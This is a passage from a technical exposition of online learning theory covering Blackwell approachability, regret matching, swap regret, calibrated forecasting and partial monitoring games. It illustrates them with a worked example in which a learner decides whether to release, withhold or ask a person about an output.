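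Condition 3 is usually much easier to check, but it has to hold for the opponent's randomized moves too. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, the payoff is 1 if the picks differ and 0 if they match, and the target is 0. The learner can match either pick if it knows the pick in advance. But against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, every reply has an expected payoff of 1/2, so the target is not approachable. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside the linear setting, the minimax step can fail and condition 3 may no longer imply condition 2. Randomizing over moves can restore the implication, but the learner then has to optimize over probability distributions on X, which is generally intractable.

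### The strategy and its rate

Blackwell's strategy uses condition 2 once per round. After t rounds with average payoff A_t, the learner does the following:

1. Find P_t, the point of S closest to A_t.
2. If A_t is already in S, play anything.
3. Otherwise, take the hyperplane through P_t at right angles to the line from P_t to A_t. S lies entirely on the far side of it from A_t.
4. Play a move that guarantees a payoff on the far side, whatever the opponent does.

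In the diagonal game, suppose the average payoff after nine rounds is (0.6, 0.4). The closest point on the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), and the hyperplane is the diagonal itself. The learner has been choosing numbers that are too high, so it plays x = 0, which guarantees x ≤ y. If the opponent plays 0.4, the new average is (0.54, 0.40), which is closer to the diagonal.

The proof, which Farina (2021), in *Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains*, sets out in full, follows the squared distance from one round to the next. Let d_t be the distance from A_t to S, and let u be the payoff in round t + 1. The new average is

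A_(t+1) = (t·A_t + u)/(t + 1).

Its distance to S is at most its distance to P_t, since P_t is in S. Expanding the square gives

(t + 1)² d_(t+1)² ≤ t² d_t² + 2t (A_t − P_t)·(u − P_t) + |u − P_t|².

The middle term is where the strategy matters. It is zero or negative exactly when u lies on the far side of the hyperplane, and step 4 guarantees this. If D is an upper bound on the distance between a payoff and the points P_t, then

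(t + 1)² d_(t+1)² ≤ t² d_t² + D².

Each round therefore adds at most D² to the quantity t² d_t². After T rounds it is at most T·D², so

d_T ≤ D/sqrt(T).

A walk gives some intuition for this. The walker takes steps of length at most D and never steps even partly in the direction from the start to her current position. By Pythagoras, she is at most D·sqrt(T) from the start after T steps. Dividing by T gives the same rate, D/sqrt(T).

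The opponent may choose y_t after seeing all earlier rounds and the probabilities in x_t. If the learner then draws an action from those probabilities, and the opponent chooses y_t before seeing the draw, the middle term is zero or negative on average and the expected squared distance is at most D²/T.

The strategy also tolerates occasional mistakes. Lee and colleagues prove that if the payoff lands on the wrong side of the hyperplane in m of the T rounds, the bound grows by a factor of at most sqrt(1 + 2m). Twelve such rounds out of 10,000 would multiply the bound by at most five. The result does not guarantee convergence for a learner that makes mistakes in a constant share of rounds.

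### From regret to regret matching

To apply the theorem to regret, let x_t be the learner's probabilities over its K actions and ℓ_t the list of losses between 0 and 1 that the opponent assigns to them. The learner's expected loss is x_t·ℓ_t. Define a payoff vector with one component per action,

r_t(a) = x_t·ℓ_t − ℓ_t(a),

which is the learner's regret against action a in that round. The target is the set of vectors with no positive component. If the average payoff is within distance d of this set, no component exceeds d, so average regret is at most d.

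Condition 3 holds because a learner who knew ℓ_t could put all its probability on an action with the lowest loss, and then no component of r_t would be positive. The target is therefore approachable, so a no-regret learner exists. The statistician James Hannan found the first such learner for a finite set of actions in the 1950s. According to Abernethy and colleagues, Blackwell pointed out around the same time that his theorem leads to essentially the same guarantee.

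Running Blackwell's strategy on this game gives an explicit algorithm. Let R_t(a) be the sum of the regrets against a up to round t, and let R⁺_t(a) be R_t(a) if this is positive and 0 otherwise. The closest point of the target to the average is the average with its positive components set to zero, so the direction from the target to the average is proportional to R⁺_t. The learner needs probabilities x such that, for every list of losses ℓ,

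Σ_a R⁺_t(a) (x·ℓ − ℓ(a)) ≤ 0.

This holds with equality if x is proportional to R⁺_t:

x_(t+1)(a) = R⁺_t(a) / Σ_b R⁺_t(b).

This rule is called regret matching because the learner plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. If no regret is positive, the learner may play any action. Farina credits the construction to the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell.

For example, suppose the cumulative regrets against three actions are (4, 1, −2). The positive parts are 4, 1 and 0, so the learner plays the actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the next losses are (1, 0, 0.5), the expected loss is 0.8 and the regrets for the round are (−0.2, 0.8, 0.3). The sum of these regrets, weighted by the positive parts, is 4 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.3 = 0. This sum is zero for any losses the opponent chooses.

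The following table shows the first four rounds with three actions, A, B and C. In the first round there are no regrets yet, and the learner plays each action with equal probability.

| Round | Probabilities (A, B, C) | Losses (A, B, C) | Expected loss | Cumulative regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0, −0.5) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 1, 0) |
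| 3 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | (0.6, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.8 | (0.7, 0.9, 0.4) |
| 4 | (0.35, 0.45, 0.2) | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.55 | (1.25, 0.45, 0.45) |

After round 1 only A has positive regret, so the learner plays A with certainty, and the opponent responds by giving A a loss of 1. This raises the regret against B and C, and the learner moves most of its probability to B. By the end, its expected total loss is 2.85. Always playing A would have given a total loss of 1.6, so the regret is 1.25.

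The recursion for the squared distance gives the bound. Let Q_t be the sum of the squares of the positive regrets. The cross term vanishes because of the cancellation, so each round increases Q_t by at most the sum of the squares of that round's regrets. With losses between 0 and 1, each of these K regrets lies between −1 and 1, so the increase is at most K. Hence Q_T ≤ KT. The largest regret is at most the square root of Q_T, so

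R(T) ≤ sqrt(KT).

In the example, this bound is sqrt(12), or about 3.5. Q_T is about 1.97 after round 4, well below the proof's limit of 12.

The bound grows faster with the number of actions, K, than the sqrt(T ln K) achievable with full information. The extra regret in the bound comes from the proof's use of Euclidean distance. If each of the K average regrets is 0.01, the learner's average regret is 0.01, but its Euclidean distance to the target is 0.01 × sqrt(K).

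Hedge, which achieves the better rate, weights each action by exp(ηR_t(a)) instead of R⁺_t(a), where η is a step size. With η = 0.5 and cumulative regrets of (4, 1, −2), it would still play the third action about 4% of the time. Its standard guarantee requires choosing η to suit the number of rounds, whereas regret matching has nothing to tune. Farina notes that regret matching and its variants are still among the most practical algorithms for learning in games. A popular variant, regret matching+, resets negative cumulative regrets to zero after every round, so the learner doesn't have to wait for an action's regret to climb back from −2 before trying it again. The variant has the same worst-case bound and usually does better in practice.

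### The equivalence with no-regret learning

Regret matching is an example of a no-regret learner built from approachability. Abernethy and colleagues proved that an algorithm for either problem can be converted into an algorithm for the other, although many people had believed that approachability was more powerful. Their result concerns online linear optimization, in which the learner picks a point x_t from a bounded convex set X, then sees a loss vector f_t and incurs the loss f_t·x_t. Regret is measured against the single point in X with the lowest total loss. Choosing probabilities over K actions is a special case.

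To turn an approachability algorithm into a no-regret learner, let the payoff vector be (f_t·x_t, −f_t), which lists the cost paid followed by the negated cost vector. Let the target be all vectors (z₀, z) such that

z₀ + z·x′ ≤ 0 for every x′ in X.

For the average payoff, the left-hand side is the learner's average regret against x′, which is its average cost minus the average cost of x′. So if the average payoff is in the target, the learner has no regret against any point of X. If the average payoff is at distance d from the target, average regret is at most (1 + |X|)·d, where |X| is the length of the longest vector in X.

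In the other direction, a no-regret learner takes over the job of choosing the hyperplane. Suppose for simplicity that the target S is a cone, meaning that it contains every sum and positive multiple of its points. In each round:

1. The no-regret learner proposes a vector θ_t of length at most 1 such that θ_t·z ≤ 0 for every z in S.
2. The player makes a move that guarantees θ_t·u(x_t, y_t) ≤ 0, which condition 2 makes possible.
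3. The no-regret learner receives −u(x_t, y_t) as its cost vector.

The distance from the average payoff to the cone is the largest value of θ·A_T over the vectors θ that step 1 allows. Step 2 ensures that the average of θ_t·u(x_t, y_t) over the vectors the learner proposed is at most zero. The distance is therefore at most the average value for the best fixed θ minus the average value for the proposed vectors, which is the learner's average regret. For a bounded target that isn't a cone, Abernethy and colleagues add a coordinate to turn it into a cone, which multiplies the bound by at most 1 + |S|.

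These reductions preserve no-regret guarantees, but they don't always preserve the best possible rate. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability*, show that the reduction from approachability to regret can turn an easy problem into a harder one. In their example, the learner chooses among several ordinary actions and one extra action. Each component of the payoff vector is the regret from not moving all the probability on the ordinary actions to a particular one of them, and the extra action doesn't count towards any component. A learner that always plays the extra action therefore has a payoff of zero in every round and never leaves the target. But the reduction produces a regret problem at least as hard as choosing among the ordinary actions with full information, where every learner's worst-case regret is at least of order sqrt(T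 ln n) for n ordinary actions. A small change to the example removes the obviously best action, and the gap between the two rates can still be made arbitrarily large.

An upper bound on regret in the reduced problem therefore transfers to the original approachability problem, but a lower bound does not. Even if regret in the reduced problem is at least of order sqrt(T), the original may allow a much faster rate, as with the copying strategy for the diagonal, whose error was 1/T.

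Dann and colleagues also show that a regret problem can be written as an approachability problem without loss if distance is measured by the largest positive component instead of Euclidean distance. Approachability algorithms then recover the optimal sqrt(T ln K) rate that regret matching misses. In the other direction, they exactly reduce any approachability problem to a generalized form of regret, which compares the learner's moves with transformed versions of those moves that may fall outside the set the learner is allowed to make. Only some of these problems are equivalent to ordinary regret problems. Even weighted regret, where regret against one action might count twice as much as regret against another, generally isn't equivalent to an unweighted problem with a fixed benchmark under the linear transformations they study.

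### Other guarantees from the same theorem

The same method works for goals other than ordinary regret. The designer writes the goal as a payoff vector and a target, then checks that the learner would have a good reply if it knew the opponent's move.

One such goal is low swap regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by consistently replacing each action with another, such as playing B whenever it played A. For K actions, the payoff vector has a component x_t(a)(ℓ_t(a) − ℓ_t(b)) for each pair of actions a and b, and the target is again the set of vectors with no positive components. A learner who knew the losses would play the best action, which makes every component zero or negative, so the target is approachable. Keeping the right version of swap regret low prevents a strategic opponent from manipulating the learner. If all players in a game have no swap regret,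 their average play converges to the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player gains from any such replacement.

When the learner chooses points from a general convex set in d dimensions, the analogous benchmark allows every linear transformation (plus a constant shift) of its choices that stays within the set. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that keeps this regret to order d·sqrt(T). The only earlier efficient algorithm had a bound of order d⁴·sqrt(T). The number of rounds needed to bring average regret down to ε therefore falls from order d⁸/ε² to order d²/ε². The paper also proves that no learner can do better than order d·sqrt(T) in general once T is at least of order d⁴.

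Their algorithm uses condition 3 directly, which helps because in this problem it is hard to project onto the target but easy to reply to a known loss. In each round, the algorithm finds the loss that would be worst for it, works out the best reply to that loss, and records the resulting point of the target. It then chooses its actual move to keep the sum of the differences between the payoffs and the recorded points short, and the Pythagorean argument gives the rate. The algorithm first has to reshape the learner's set of choices. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that this step may be slow, and they don't count it in the running time.

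A second goal is gradient equilibrium, in which the average slope of the losses at the learner's chosen points goes to zero. For a forecaster with squared-error loss, the slope is the forecast minus the outcome, so gradient equilibrium means that the average forecast matches the average outcome in the long run. For a learner that sets an upper limit intended to cover 90% of outcomes, it can mean that the limit does cover 90% of them in the long run. The payoff vector is the negated slope, and the target is the single point zero. Lee and colleagues prove that condition 2 is necessary and sufficient for achieving gradient equilibrium. They also prove that one can convert an algorithm for gradient equilibrium into one for approachability, and vice versa, while increasing the error by at most a constant factor.

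Gradient equilibrium and low regret are different goals. If the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, a forecaster who repeats the previous outcome makes errors of +1 and −1 that cancel on average. But she is off by 1 in every round, so her squared error is four times that of always forecasting 0.5, and her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

Calibrated forecasting is a third application. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Suppose that in round t she chooses each forecast i/m, for i = 0, 1, ..., m, with probability w_t(i). The payoff vector has components w_t(i)(y_t − i/m), where y_t is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and the target is the set of vectors whose absolute components sum to at most 1/(2m). If she knew the true chance of rain, she could announce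 the nearest available forecast, which is off by at most 1/(2m). The target is therefore approachable, and she can be calibrated even if an adversary controls the weather. Abernethy and colleagues used their reduction to build the first efficient algorithm for calibrated forecasting. In each round it randomizes between at most two neighbouring forecasts and runs in time of order ln m. After T rounds, its calibration error beyond the allowed 1/(2m) is of order sqrt(m/T).

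### What the learner has to observe

All of these strategies start from the average payoff so far, so the learner must be able to compute its payoff vector after every round. For regret matching, the learner must know the difference between its expected loss and the loss of each action, including those it didn't take. Full information provides this, but bandit feedback and comparisons don't.

The learner can use an estimate in place of the payoff vector if the estimate's errors average out. Under bandit feedback, it can divide the loss it observes by the probability of the action it took, and record zero for every other action. If it had a 10% chance of taking action a and saw a loss of 0.3, it records a loss of 3. Since it records this only a tenth of the time, the estimate is right on average. This requires every action to have a positive probability, but regret matching often assigns a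 probability of zero, so the learner has to explore by sometimes choosing an action uniformly at random. More exploration adds loss directly, while less exploration makes the estimates larger, which increases D. Balancing these two effects in the recursion gives regret of order (KT)^(2/3). Better bandit algorithms achieve sqrt(KT), so the extra regret here comes from the method, not the feedback.

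Estimates that are wrong on average are a more serious problem. If each component has an expected error of up to b, the learner still drives its estimated regret to zero, but its true average regret can stay as high as b. For example, a reward model that systematically overrates long answers by 0.05 could cause a regret of 0.05 per round, however many rounds the learner runs.

For comparisons, an estimate that is right on average may not exist. In the earlier example, two worlds produce the same record of wins, but A's average advantage differs by 0.8 between them. Any estimate that uses only the winners is therefore off by at least 0.4 in one of the worlds. The Bradley-Terry model rules out such pairs of worlds.

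When the learner sees its payoff vector, the theorem guarantees that the total error grows no faster than sqrt(T) if the conditions hold, and in proportion to T otherwise. When payoffs are hidden, the error can also grow at rates in between, such as T^(2/3), if the learner has to take bad actions to find out how the good ones compare. Dann and colleagues note that hidden payoffs have their own literature within approachability theory.

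## How to find the lowest regret the feedback allows

A learner can achieve low regret without ever seeing a loss if it can work out from its signals how its actions compare. How low depends on how much extra loss it must accept to get those signals. For problems with finitely many actions and outcomes, the rate can be worked out from two tables, which list the loss and the signal for each action and outcome. Minimax regret over T rounds is always either zero or grows like sqrt(T), T^(2/3) or T.

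### The loss table and the signal table

In a finite partial monitoring game, a loss table gives the loss of each action under each outcome, and a signal table gives the signal. The learner knows both tables. Before the first round, an opponent secretly fixes a sequence of T outcomes. In each round, the learner takes an action and sees the resulting signal, but not the outcome or the loss. The benchmark is the best fixed action in hindsight.

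For example, suppose a system produces outputs that are either sound or flawed. For each output, the learner can release it, withhold it or ask a person about it. Asking takes up the round, incurs a loss of c and reveals whether the output is sound.

| Action | Loss if sound | Loss if flawed | Signal if sound | Signal if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| Withhold | 1 | 0 | none | none |
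| Ask a person | c | c | "sound" | "flawed" |

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use the same tables for a spam filter that can answer "don't know".

If a share p of the outputs is flawed, the average loss per round is p for releasing, 1 − p for withholding and c for asking. The best action therefore depends on p and c.

| Cost of asking | Release is best | Asking is best | Withholding is best |
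|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.3 | p below 0.3 | p between 0.3 and 0.7 | p above 0.7 |
| c = 0.7 | p below 0.5 | never | p above 0.5 |

### Neighbours and observability

Two actions are neighbours if the ranges in which they are best share a boundary. With c = 0.3, releasing and asking are neighbours, and so are asking and withholding. With c = 0.7, the only neighbours are releasing and withholding. With more than two outcomes, the outcome frequencies for which an action is best form a region with flat sides. With three outcomes, all possible frequencies form a triangle, which the actions divide into polygons. Two actions are then neighbours if their polygons share an edge, not just a corner.

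To choose between two neighbours a and b, the learner has to estimate the difference between their losses. It can do so if there is a weight v(k, s) for each action k and signal s such that, for every outcome i,

Σ_k v(k, Φ(k, i)) = ℓ(a, i) − ℓ(b, i),

where ℓ(a, i) is the loss of action a under outcome i and Φ(k, i) is the signal from action k. If the learner takes action k with probability P(k) and sees signal s, then v(k, s)/P(k) is an estimate of the loss difference that is right on average.

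A game is globally observable if such weights exist for every pair of neighbours. It is locally observable if, for each pair of neighbours a and b, the weights can be zero for every action except a, b and any action whose loss is a fixed weighted average of theirs under every outcome. When a and b are nearly tied, all of these actions do about equally well, so the learner can compare a and b with little added regret exactly when it needs to.

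With c = 0.3, the loss of releasing minus the loss of asking is −0.3 for a sound output and 0.7 for a flawed one. The learner can use these two numbers as weights on the person's two answers and give every other signal a weight of zero. This uses only signals from asking, which is one of the two neighbours. The same method works for asking and withholding, so the game is locally observable. With c = 0.7, the neighbours are releasing and withholding, and the loss of releasing minus the loss of withholding is −1 for a sound output and 1 for a flawed one. The learner can again use these numbers as weights on the person's answers, but asking is neither one of the neighbours nor an average of them. An equal average of releasing and withholding loses 0.5 under both outcomes, while asking loses 0.7. The game is therefore globally but not locally observable. If the learner can't ask, every signal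 is the same for sound and flawed outputs, so no weights can produce −1 for sound outputs and 1 for flawed ones.

For larger tables, one can check observability with linear algebra. Each action and signal has a row, with a 1 for every outcome that produces that signal under that action and a 0 for every other outcome. A pair of actions is globally observable exactly when the difference between their loss rows is a weighted sum of these signal rows. The test for local observability uses only the signal rows from the permitted actions.

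### The classification theorem

The classification theorem states that these properties determine the rate of minimax regret in every finite game.

| Type of game | Minimax regret | Example | At T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours, because one action is always best | 0 | c = 0 | 0 |
| Has neighbours and is locally observable | order sqrt(T) | c = 0.3 | 1,000 |
| Globally but not locally observable | order T^(2/3) | c = 0.7 | 10,000 |
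| Not globally observable | order T | no asking | a constant share of 1,000,000 |

The usual names for these types are trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. In the example without asking, the constant share is exactly one half. The learner loses 1 whenever it withholds a sound output or releases a flawed one. It receives the same signals whether all outputs are sound or all are flawed, so its expected losses in those two cases add up to T, and at least one of them is at least T/2. Deciding by a fair coin toss every round achieves T/2.

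The person's answers are identical with c = 0.3 and c = 0.7, but the regret rates differ, so the informativeness of the feedback doesn't determine the rate by itself. The rate also depends on how much worse the informative action is than the actions the learner is trying to compare.

The theorem took nearly two decades to prove. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed in 2001 that in any finite game, regret is either of order T or at most of order T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. In 2006 Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz lowered the second rate to T^(2/3) and found a game in which no learner can do better. Antos, Bartók and colleagues then classified almost all games with two outcomes in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011). Bartók and colleagues extended this in 2014 to all finite games without degenerate actions, which are sometimes tied for best but never best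 alone. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) added the degenerate games and corrected errors in earlier proofs. They later removed the remaining logarithmic factor from the sqrt(T) bound.

Asking a person at c = 0.5 is a degenerate action because it ties with the other two when half the outputs are flawed and is worse than one of them otherwise. Regret is still of order sqrt(T), because asking has the same expected loss as an equal mixture of releasing and withholding. A learner that would release with probability 0.9 and withhold with probability 0.1 can take 0.1 from each and ask with probability 0.2, and its expected loss stays the same whatever the outcome. The algorithm in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* uses this kind of swap. It runs a copy of Hedge among the neighbours of each action, combines the copies into one distribution, and then moves some probability to informative degenerate actions.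 Exploring at a fixed rate would not achieve sqrt(T) regret.

With two outcomes, every action either reveals the outcome or reveals nothing, and Antos and colleagues give a test that needs no algebra. The test takes the actions that are best for some range of p, in order of their loss under the first outcome. If no two consecutive actions are both uninformative, regret is at most of order sqrt(T). In one of their examples, an orchard tastes apples before selling them. Tasting reveals whether an apple is rotten but makes a healthy one unsaleable. This is like withholding an output and then finding out whether it was flawed, and regret is of order sqrt(T) even if the learner can't ask anybody. The same would hold if the learner instead found out later whether released outputs were flawed, since only one of the two consecutive actions has to be informative.

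### Where the T^(2/3) comes from

Suppose c = 0.7 and the share of flawed outputs is either 1/2 + e or 1/2 − e, for some small e. The learner has to find out which. After n questions, the share of "flawed" answers varies randomly by about 1/sqrt(n), so the learner needs about 1/e² questions. Each question adds about 0.2 more to the regret than releasing or withholding does, however small e is. If the learner asks far fewer questions, it can't tell the two cases apart, and in at least one of them it chooses wrongly in a constant share of rounds. Each wrong choice loses 2e more than the right one, so the regret from these choices is of order eT.

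The learner therefore faces a regret of about 1/e² or about eT, whichever is smaller. The opponent makes this as large as possible by choosing e so that the two are equal:

1/e² = eT, so e = T^(−1/3), and both are T^(2/3).

With T = 1,000,000, e is 0.01. Finding out whether 49% or 51% of the outputs are flawed takes about 10,000 questions, and not finding out adds about 10,000 to the regret over the million rounds.

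A learner can match this rate. If it asks n questions and then acts on the answers, its regret is of order n + T/sqrt(n), which is lowest when n is about T^(2/3). In an adversarial environment, it has to spread the questions randomly over all rounds, because the opponent could otherwise change the share of flawed outputs once the questions stop.

With c = 0.3, the difficult case is when the share of flawed outputs is near 0.3, where releasing and asking are almost equally good. If they differ by e, each question adds at most about e to the regret, so 1/e² questions add about 1/e. Setting 1/e equal to eT gives e = 1/sqrt(T) and a regret of order sqrt(T).

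A learner with regret this low may still ask many questions. If half the outputs are flawed and c = 0.3, asking is the best action, so the learner asks in almost every one of the million rounds.

The rate changes abruptly at c = 0.5, but regret over a fixed number of rounds changes gradually. If c = 0.5 + k, the same calculation gives a regret of about k^(1/3) T^(2/3), which exceeds sqrt(T) only after about 1/k² rounds, or a million rounds for c = 0.501. A designer with fewer rounds than this can treat the game as easy.

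Minimax regret is also a worst case over p. Suppose c = 0.7 and outputs are flawed independently with probability 0.3. After 173 questions, the chance that most of the answers were "flawed" is below one in a million. Each question adds 0.4 to the regret compared with releasing, so a learner that stops asking at that point has a regret of about 70 rather than 10,000. Lattimore and Szepesvári list designing learners that adapt to a broad range of such easier environments as an open problem.

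The example assumes that the person is always right. Random mistakes with a known probability are a garbling of correct answers, so by the simulation argument they can't lower minimax regret. In this game, they also don't change the rate at which regret grows. If the person is right 80% of the time, the learner can use weights of 5/3 and −5/3 instead of 1 and −1. The average weight for a flawed output is then 0.8 × 5/3 − 0.2 × 5/3 = 1, as required. The larger weights make the estimates noisier by a constant factor. At 50% accuracy, no weights work. They also don't work if an opponent can choose when the person is wrong, because the same answers could then come from mostly sound or mostly flawed outputs.

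### Information-directed sampling

The classification shows which rate is possible, but a designer also needs a learner that achieves it. Two popular methods fail in some games. Thompson sampling takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, and optimistic methods take the action that could plausibly be best. When c = 0.7, asking is never the best action, so both methods never ask and therefore learn nothing.

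Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy proposed in 2014, weighs regret against information directly. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, apply it to partial monitoring. In each round the learner does the following:

1. For each action a, estimate the regret Δ(a) of taking it in this round.
2. For each action a, calculate the information I(a) that its signal would provide.
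3. Choose the probabilities μ that minimize the information ratio Δ(μ)²/I(μ), where Δ(μ) and I(μ) are the averages of Δ(a) and I(a) under μ.
4. Draw an action from μ and update the estimates.

There is always a minimizing μ that uses at most two actions, so the learner can search over pairs.

The regret bound takes only a few lines. Suppose the ratio is at most α in every round. Then the expected regret in round t satisfies

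Δ_t ≤ sqrt(α I_t).

Summing over T rounds and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

Σ_t Δ_t ≤ sqrt(α) Σ_t sqrt(I_t) ≤ sqrt(α T Σ_t I_t).

The total information Σ_t I_t can't exceed what there is to learn. If γ is an upper limit on it, then

R(T) ≤ sqrt(αγT).

A learner whose ratio stays bounded can have high regret in a round only if it learns a lot in that round, and the total amount it can learn is limited. For example, if I measures information about which of K actions is best, γ is at most ln K. The bound also requires the estimates Δ(a) to be at least as large as the true regrets, apart from rare errors that add little.

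With c = 0.7 and p close to 1/2, the ratio grows without limit as the learner becomes more certain. Suppose the action that currently looks better has an estimated regret of e and provides no information, while asking has a regret of 0.2. The ratio is lowest when the learner asks with probability e/(0.2 − e), which is about 11% for e = 0.02 and about 1% for e = 0.002. The average regret is then 2e, about half of it from asking. When the uncertainty is e, one answer provides information of order e², so the average information per round is of order e³. The ratio is therefore of order e²/e³ = 1/e.

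The ratio of *cubed* regret to information does stay bounded, since both are of order e³. If this ratio is at most α, then Δ_t ≤ (αI_t)^(1/3), and Hölder's inequality, a generalization of Cauchy-Schwarz, gives

R(T) ≤ (αγ)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

A learner doesn't need to know in advance which of the two ratios to use. The probabilities that minimize the squared ratio also keep the cubed ratio to at most twice its minimum, so the same algorithm achieves the right power of T in both easy and hard games.

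Lattimore and Szepesvári used the same kind of argument to obtain explicit constants. They proved that minimax regret equals the highest regret that any prior over outcome sequences can force on a learner who knows the prior. An upper bound that holds for every prior is therefore also a bound on minimax regret. For K actions and weights no larger than v in absolute value, they obtain

R(T) ≤ v K^(3/2) sqrt(8T ln K) for locally observable games, and

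R(T) ≤ 3 (vKT)^(2/3) (ln K / 2)^(1/3) for globally observable games.

In the example with T = 1,000,000, these bounds are about 7,700 for c = 0.3 (where v = 0.5 is enough) and 51,000 for c = 0.7 (where v = 1). They are roughly five to eight times the figures without constants, but still a small fraction of a million. The proof shows that a learner with this regret exists but does not construct one. The constants can be much worse in larger games because the general bound on v grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, which Lattimore and Szepesvári believe is unavoidable in general.

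### Linear partial monitoring

Tables quickly become too large. Ten actions that each either succeed or fail in a round already give 2^10 = 1,024 outcomes, and every further action doubles the number. Kirschner and colleagues avoid this by describing each action with a list of features. An unknown vector θ determines everything the learner wants to know:

expected reward of action a = φ_a·θ, and signal = M_a θ + noise.

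Here φ_a is a known feature vector and M_a is a known matrix. In an ordinary linear bandit, the signal is the reward plus noise, so M_a consists of the single row φ_a. Linear partial monitoring differs only in that the signal need not be the noisy reward. Modeling the ten actions then takes a ten-dimensional θ instead of 1,024 outcomes.

Observability carries over. When θ can vary in every direction, a game is globally observable if, for any two actions that can each be the best one, the difference φ_a − φ_b is a weighted sum of rows of the matrices M_k. Whether a large difference in reward can hide behind a weak signal also matters. For a direction ν in which θ might vary, Kirschner and colleagues compare the squared change in the reward difference with the squared change in the strongest signal:

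α = max over ν, a and b of min over k of ((φ_a − φ_b)·ν)² / |M_k ν|².

This alignment constant is finite exactly when the game is globally observable. Local observability requires a similar constant to stay bounded when the learner may use only actions whose regret is at most a constant multiple of the regret of the actions not yet ruled out.

To run information-directed sampling, the learner estimates θ by least squares and keeps a confidence region of values that fit the data. The estimated regret of an action is the largest regret it would have for any θ in the region. Its information is the expected shrinkage of the region on a logarithmic scale. If the signals depend on r dimensions of θ, the total information is at most of order r ln T. Regret is then of order r sqrt(αT) ln T in locally observable games, where α is now the local constant, and α^(1/3) r T^(2/3) ln T in games that are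 only globally observable. Kirschner and colleagues also cover rounds that begin with a context, such as a user's prompt, and classify a form of dueling bandits as locally observable.

These results hold for random environments, in which θ never changes. The four-way classification also requires a finite number of actions. With a continuous range of actions, the rate depends on the curvature of the action set as well, and a full classification is still an open problem.

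The assumptions about θ can also change the type of game. Suppose one action always pays 1, another always pays 0, and neither gives a signal. If θ is a list of outcome probabilities, the first action is best and regret is zero. If the same game is modeled with a θ that can be any vector of length at most 1, the learner can't rule out that the second action is better, and regret is of order T. So before concluding that feedback is too weak, it is worth checking whether the model allows situations that can't occur.

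### Approachability with hidden payoffs

Blackwell's strategy also needs the average payoff, which the learner can't compute when payoffs are hidden. In *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2018, first published in 2011), Perchet found the condition that replaces Blackwell's. Suppose the opponent's moves have frequencies y. The learner can find out, at most, the probability of each signal under each of its own actions. Perchet calls this list of probabilities a flag. Different values of y may have the same flag, and the learner then can't tell them apart, however long it plays.

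A closed convex target S is approachable if and only if, for every flag, the learner has a reply x such that the payoff u(x, y) lies in S for every opponent move y with that flag. When the learner sees the opponent's moves, each flag corresponds to a single y, and this becomes Blackwell's condition that for every y, the learner has a reply x that puts u(x, y) in S.

Perchet shows that two classical facts can fail when payoffs are hidden. With visible payoffs, a closed convex target is approachable if every half-space containing it is. Such a target is also always either approachable or excludable, where excludable means that the opponent can keep the average payoff at least some fixed distance away from it.

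The diagonal game, in which the target is x = y, shows how. Suppose the learner receives no signals, so it can no longer copy the opponent's last move. Every half-space containing the diagonal is still approachable, because the learner can guarantee each one by repeating a single move, which requires no signals. The diagonal itself is not approachable, because there is only one flag and no single x equals every y. But the opponent can't exclude the diagonal either. The learner can alternate between stretches of 0 and stretches of 1, each much longer than the last, so that its average moves back and forth between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Whatever the opponent does, the two players' averages then come arbitrarily close to each other again and again.

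*A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2018) proves that signals never affect whether a half-space is approachable. It also recovers a half-space condition for general convex targets by modifying the payoffs to account for what the signals leave uncertain.

We can use Perchet's condition to check whether a no-regret learner exists, but not how fast its regret grows. In the ask-a-person example, the answers identify p, so the learner has a good reply for every flag, whether c is 0.3 or 0.7. If the learner can't ask, all values of p have the same flag, and no single reply is good for every p. A milder form of regret for hopeless games uses a benchmark that is achievable with the available signals. Without asking, the lowest loss a learner can guarantee is 1/2 per round, so a learner that tosses a coin has no regret by this standard.

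Perchet's strategy relies on calibrated forecasts of the flags. It needs more computation with each round, and Mannor and colleagues note that one can't infer a rate from it. *Robust approachability and regret minimization in games with partial monitoring* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2011) gives a more practical method. It replaces each round's payoff with the set of all payoffs compatible with what the learner can know. The learner then steers the average of these sets. If all of that average ends up close to the target, the true average payoff must be close too. The computation per round stays constant when the target has finitely many flat sides.

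The distance between the average payoff and such a target shrinks at a rate of T^(−1/5), compared with T^(−1/2) when payoffs are visible. Ignoring constants, the distance after a million rounds is about 0.063 instead of 0.001, and reaching a distance of 0.01 takes 10 billion rounds instead of 10,000. The T^(−1/5) rate is an upper bound for one strategy, and the feedback may allow a faster rate. For ordinary regret it does, because the classification theorem gives an average regret of order T^(−1/3) or better in every globally observable game. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that the rates from this more general theory do not reduce to the optimal ones in their setting.

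### A limited number of answers

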